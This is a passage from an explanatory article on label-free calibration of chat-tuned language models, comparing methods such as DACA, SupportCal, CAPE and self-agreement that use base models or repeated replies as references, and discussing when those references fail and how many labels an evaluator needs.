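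In the invented example, support is 20/40 = 0.5. If two other base models have ratios of 0.6 and 0.8, corroboration is 0.7 and the weight is 0.35. The 20 disagreements then count as 7. This happens to be the right number, but the method can't guarantee that because the right number depends on accuracy.

Corroboration from other base models helps when the original base model has no strong preference and its support provides little information. On MathQA, weighting by support alone gave Qwen2.5-14B an ECE of 8.4%, compared with 6.1% for both DACA and the full method. However, SupportCal selects the combination of other base models that most supports the chat-tuned model's answers. Models trained on similar text could share an error and corroborate a wrong answer.

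The next table gives average ECE. It includes CAPE, a simpler method that averages each model's predictions over different orders of the options and needs no reference model.

| Questions | Models | Before | CAPE | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 12 | 31.9% | 18.0% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| MathQA | 7 | 26.4% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 6 | – | – | 16.6% | 15.1% |

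SupportCal had a lower ECE than DACA for nearly every model, but the gains were uneven. More than half of the total improvement on MathQA came from Yi-1.5-9B, whose ECE fell from 19.8% to 11.3%. On MathQA, CAPE did slightly better than DACA and beat both DACA and SupportCal for some models, but it was much worse on MedMCQA. On TweetEval, both reference-based methods left a large error, possibly because the base models were poorly calibrated on that task.

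### Is the base model calibrated on the task?

Both methods depend on the base model being calibrated on the questions at hand, and it isn't always. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the base models of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B score free-form answers written by their chat-tuned versions, using the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. The scores had an ECE of 3% to 11% on TriviaQA, but 16% to 32% on three other factual question sets (Natural Questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD). On those three sets, a temperature fitted with labels gave an ECE of 5% to 13%. The base model's scores were still better calibrated than the chat-tuned model's own, which had an ECE of 36% to 60%.

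Kong and colleagues found an example on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. The base version of Ministral-3-8B had an ECE of 13.5%, and DACA barely improved the chat-tuned version, from 16.9% to 16.7%. Fitting a temperature with labelled answers lowered this only to 11.1%, so using the base model as the reference wasn't the only problem. Their own method, which can adjust each confidence level separately, lowered it to 5.7%. But on another set of questions, their method left Llama-3.1-8B at 13.4%, compared with 4.5% for DACA.

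An overconfident base model can hide the fault completely. In these invented cases, both models always choose the same answer:

| Case | Base confidence | Chat confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence implied by the base model | Actual overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening only | 60% | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Added knowledge | 60% | 90% | 90% | 30 points | 0 |
| Overconfident base | 85% | 87% | 60% | 2 points | 27 points |

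In the last case, with two options, DACA would fit a temperature of 1.1 and leave nearly all the overconfidence in place. Head-bias statistics would also show almost nothing, because the two models' probabilities hardly differ. The opposite error, mistaking a justified rise in confidence for overconfidence, can occur when base models reason step by step through maths problems, a setting in which Nakkiran and colleagues found them underconfident.

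A base model that is calibrated over all questions may not be calibrated on the ones DACA keeps. Suppose it assigns 60% probability to its answer on each of 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A more accurate chat-tuned model agrees with it on 700 of them, including 560 of the 600 the base model got right. The base model is right on 80% of those 700 questions, yet DACA would set the chat-tuned model's confidence to about 60%.

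The assumption is even less reliable for models that reason at length before answering, as many current chat models do. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, had five Qwen3 base models score answers from their reasoning versions. A variant of ECE that squares the gaps ranged from 22% to 66%. The AUROC was between 0.34 and 0.51, so the base models' scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and often worse. The researchers suggest that the long reasoning texts are too unlike what the base models learned to predict.

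They used the model's agreement with itself as the reference instead. Their method generates two replies per question, records whether the answers match, and learns from many questions how often an answer with a given score recurs. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, this cut the average ECE of token probabilities from 19.7% to 6.9%, while a version trained on labelled answers reached 5.1%. This approach has a similar limit:

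|accuracy − confidence| ≤ |agreement − confidence| + |accuracy − agreement|

Researchers can use unlabelled replies to match a model's confidence to how often its replies agree, but not to check whether that agreement matches accuracy. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.5% on maths and 9.4% on factual questions.

### What an evaluator can report

DACA and SupportCal fit their temperatures without labels, but their developers used answer keys to show that the methods work. For example, Luo, Lin and colleagues fitted each temperature on 30% of the questions and computed ECE from labelled answers to the other 70%. An evaluator without labels can apply either method but can't check whether it helped.

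An evaluator with only unlabelled questions can report how much more confident the chat-tuned model is than its base model, how often the two disagree, and how often repeated replies contradict each other. An estimate of overconfidence should include the assumption it depends on, as in "If the base model is calibrated on these questions, the chat-tuned model is overconfident by 30 points." Contradictory replies imply a minimum level of overconfidence without that assumption, provided each question has one right answer.

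A small random sample of labelled questions is enough to detect large overconfidence. Suppose the evaluator labels 100 questions in the table's last case and finds 60 right answers. The standard error of the accuracy is about 5 points, so the chat-tuned model's overconfidence is between roughly 17 and 37 points. The same labels show that the base model is also overconfident and shouldn't serve as the reference. Detecting overconfidence of only 3 points takes about 1,000 labels, which reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points.

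With few labels, the difference between average confidence and accuracy is more reliable than ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model has 100 answers spread evenly over five bins, with an accuracy near 80% in each, its measured ECE will be about 7% by chance alone.

When labels are scarce, they may be more useful for checking the reference than for fitting a temperature. Kong and colleagues recommend using a small labelled set to check the reference, and DACA's results on MMLU suggest that unlabelled questions can replace such a set for fitting the temperature. The labelled questions should come from the task being evaluated. For Llama-3.1-8B, Tan, Yang and colleagues found that a temperature fitted with labels on one question set gave an ECE 8.9 points higher, on average, on other sets.

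The labels also have to be reliable. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that labels from one annotator with unknown error rates don't generally determine the calibration error. In its example, the same data fit a calibration error of either 12.5% or 15.6%. An evaluator who uses another language model to mark the answers therefore can't generally determine the calibration error without knowing how often that model makes mistakes.
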